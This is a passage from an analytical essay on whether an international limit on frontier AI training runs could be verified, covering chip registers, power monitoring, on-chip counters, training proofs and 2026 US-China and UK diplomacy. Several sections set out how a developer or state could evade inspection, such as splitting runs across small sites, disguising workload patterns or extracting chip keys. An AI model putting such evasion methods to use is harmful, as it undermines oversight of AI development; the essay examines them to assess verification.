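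It says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. If all this existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause when the other leading developers verifiably did.

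The company could pause alone immediately, but it says this would accomplish "much less" because another company would take the lead and there would still be no wider discussion of what to do.

Anthropic considers AI harder to verify than missiles. Training runs are easier to hide than silos, the chips and data have many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly kept going could end up in the lead. The essay cites the INF Treaty as a verification system that worked, but says that such systems took decades to build and "We don't have that long." That is fair if the decades include the earlier arms talks and the time spent developing spy satellites. Negotiating the INF inspection rules took much less time, so the lack of time is a better reason to start building verification equipment now than to expect talks to fail.

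Scientific American reported that sceptics could read such warnings as a business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining the "hype train" about self-improving AI. Anthropic's conditional promise is open to this suspicion, because it requires nothing of the company as long as nobody can verify a pause. The essay also doesn't say what would trigger a pause.

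Anthropic promised to research verification and to bring governments and competitors together to discuss it. It has since let in outside evaluators who could see whether it had stopped a training run, but China would have no obvious reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

### Goldstein's reply

The technology analyst Gordon Goldstein replied for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. One heading in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) is "Why the AI race can't slow down", but Goldstein concludes that companies should attempt AI arms control even though it is unlikely to succeed.

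Goldstein describes five obstacles and attributes four of them to Anthropic: time is short, the history of arms control is a poor guide, inspectors would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and a pause would depend on the companies that make chips. The sentence Goldstein quotes for the last one actually comes from Anthropic's description of a future in which AI improves itself, but the point is still sound because nobody could enforce a limit on training without controlling the supply of chips.

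The fifth obstacle is China, which Anthropic's essay never mentions. Goldstein thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce America's lead. Even if that is true, an agreement is still possible. The Soviets also had a selfish reason to sign the INF Treaty, because it removed American missiles in Germany that could hit Soviet territory. Governments are more likely to keep agreements that serve their interests.

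### A limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 calculations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that preceded the H200, can do about 10^15 calculations a second and in practice might manage 40% of that. Since 100 days are about 8.6 million seconds, a run that reached the limit in that time would need

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.6 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000 chips

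If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the project would draw around 430 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. A project using newer chips would need fewer of them to do the same work.

Inspectors trying to catch a run like this would need a list of data centres, a count of their chips, a way to check what the chips are doing, and a way to find unlisted data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed measures by how ready they are, from already in use to existing only as ideas. The ratings are one computer scientist's reading of published research, so they could miss any progress that chip companies or intelligence agencies have made in secret.

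### Declaring the data centres

Each country would list its large data centres, with their locations, owners, power supplies and numbers of chips, much as the INF parties listed their missile sites. Governments could do this now. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report very large training runs and clusters of chips, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari also considers visits by inspectors possible with current technology.

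So far, governments have relied on what companies tell them. No American, European or British system includes an independent technical check on the figures companies report. Foreign inspectors have no right to enter American or Chinese data centres, and only an agreement between the two governments could grant them that right.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could count the chips using a global register like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Ansari thinks this is achievable soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips in 2023. Customs records already help investigators trace where chips go.

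Once there is a register, inspectors can check a random sample of the listed chips instead of finding every one. If a country had secretly moved 10% of the chips on its list, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had moved only 1%, the same chance would require a sample of about 460, which is still manageable.

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is. The server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key, and the server would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. By one estimate, such a system would cost under $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support it, but a state with a good laboratory might extract a chip's key and send the replies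 from somewhere else.

The biggest gap is in the records, because a register that began now would miss chips that companies have already sold, including the many that reached China through middlemen despite American export controls. It would cover Huawei's chips only if China let inspectors see its factories' records.

### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector inside a data centre still can't see what the chips are computing. INF inspectors had a similar problem telling the SS-20 from the SS-25, but they could distinguish the missiles by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical test that experts on both sides would accept.

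Software can already recognise AI training from the way a cluster uses power and moves data, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody in those tests was trying to fool the software. A developer could change these patterns to disguise a training run, and researchers have not systematically tested how well the software would detect that.

A more direct method is to count calculations on the chip itself. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner could tamper with them. No working prototype of a secure counter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips.

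Inspectors could also ask for proof of how a developer had trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model during training, along with a record of the data used at each stage. An inspector would pick a few stages at random, start from the copy saved at that point, repeat the training and check that the result matched the next copy. They could use a computer cluster that both sides trusted, so that no secrets leaked. Researchers have published early versions of this method, but nobody has shown that it is secure against cheating or practical for a frontier model.

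An owner can also attack its own chips in a laboratory. Altering thousands of chips one by one would take enormous effort, so no chip has to withstand every attack. Ansari argues that it is enough if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later, like a broken IAEA seal. A secret flaw that a government builds into every chip at the factory would be more serious, because it would leave no signs of damage for inspectors to find.

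The rule would also need careful wording. A developer could stop just below the limit and then improve the model with further training on a narrower task, which usually takes less than 1% as many calculations. The developer could also let the finished model calculate for longer before it answers. As with Russia's missile tests, each step could be legal, but together they could produce what the agreement was meant to prevent.

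A complete halt would be easier to check than a limit, because an inspector would only need to confirm that the chips were switched off. But it would shut down the AI services that people and businesses use, so governments are unlikely to choose it except in an emergency.

### Looking for hidden sites

A secret site with 290,000 chips would be hard to hide. Electricity companies would notice a new customer drawing 430 megawatts, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. These methods work today, but they can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Ansari found no study of how often they would raise false alarms.

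A developer could split the work between, say, 100 sites, each with about 2,900 chips and drawing a little over 4 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Those models were far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to match them.

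Splitting the work would hide the buildings, but the cheater would still have to obtain 290,000 chips. If the chip register were reasonably complete, inspectors could notice that the chips were missing, even without knowing where they had gone.

Verification can be useful without being perfect. The American negotiator Paul Nitze called a treaty effectively verifiable if the other country would detect a serious violation in time to respond. For this limit, that would mean detecting the run within about 100 days. With current methods, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of doing that if the run took place in one large data centre, but a much poorer chance if a government spread it across many small ones.

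### Baker's conclusion, three years later

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compared the verification of AI treaties with that of nuclear ones. It concluded, in a sentence Ansari quotes, that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable difficulties would fall to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". The preparations included secure and affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly expand. Baker was writing about AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

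Some later developments support this. Engineers have published detailed designs for secure monitoring, and companies have started to let outside evaluators in. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large AI projects, including separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers, though many of the technologies still have to be built and tested. Using several methods makes detection much more likely. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time.

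But governments have not made most of the preparations. If chip companies had begun work on secure counters when Ansari's study appeared in April 2026, enough chips would not have them until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also warns that by about 2032 chip manufacturing may have spread too widely for the countries now leading it to insist on such features.

Better algorithms, which also weaken export controls over time, threaten Baker's conclusion even more. If, for example, the number of calculations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that takes 290,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after three years, about 1,200 after five, and 44 after eight, few enough to fit in a small room. Baker's assumption about thousands of chips would fail long before then.

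AI may also speed this up. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 its best model achieved about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in a real training run, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. Still, the results show that AI is getting better at the kind of work that makes chip limits outdated.

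Governments could keep lowering the limit, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller data centres. So the approach Baker described can probably work for some years, but not indefinitely. How many years depends partly on whether an agreement also slows research on algorithms, which would be much harder to inspect than data centres.

### What governments have agreed

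Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House said afterwards that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on the name, preferring "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

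The new channel for AI incidents doesn't limit anything, but it could later carry declarations of data centres. The INF parties exchanged their missile data in a similar way, through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments had set up to send each other notifications and so avoid misunderstandings.

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but in Shenzhen in November he said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Neither leader has publicly accepted inspections of data centres or a limit on training.

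China won't accept nuclear reductions while its arsenal is much smaller, and it might similarly reject a rule that fixed the current ratio of chips. A cap on the size of training runs would suit it better, because American companies have more compute and would reach the cap first, and Chinese companies could then catch up. That gives Washington a reason to dislike the cap, but the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty even though it had to destroy a thousand more missiles than the United States did.

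Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could commit them to the principle of independent checks. The proposal does not include a limit on how fast or how far companies develop AI.

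Fujimoto and Benz, who are mainly concerned with military AI, think it may be too early for arms control and suggest that countries begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. The incident channel and the Manchester Compact both fit that description.

### "Cannot be verified" and "has not been agreed"

People who say that a slowdown is impossible often combine the objection that nobody could check whether China was keeping its word with the objection that China would never agree. These are separate problems, because engineers can work on ways to check compliance, but only governments can settle whether there is an agreement.

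Being able to verify a treaty doesn't guarantee that countries will agree to one. American and Russian inspectors knew how to count each other's missiles and warheads under New START, but the treaty still expired without a replacement. For AI, declarations, visits to data centres and measurements of their power use are technically possible today, but there is no agreement to use them. Secure counters on chips and proof of how a developer trained a model couldn't be used yet even if Trump and Xi agreed tomorrow. A small training run on a few dozen chips may never be verifiable.

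The objections also affect each other, since a government is more willing to sign an agreement it can check. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It did not take effect for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. By the end of 1990 the two governments had agreed on verification rules and the treaty was in force.

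The United States and China could try something similar by each opening one data centre to the other's engineers. They wouldn't have to agree on any limit first, and they would learn which verification methods work when the owner is trying to defeat them.
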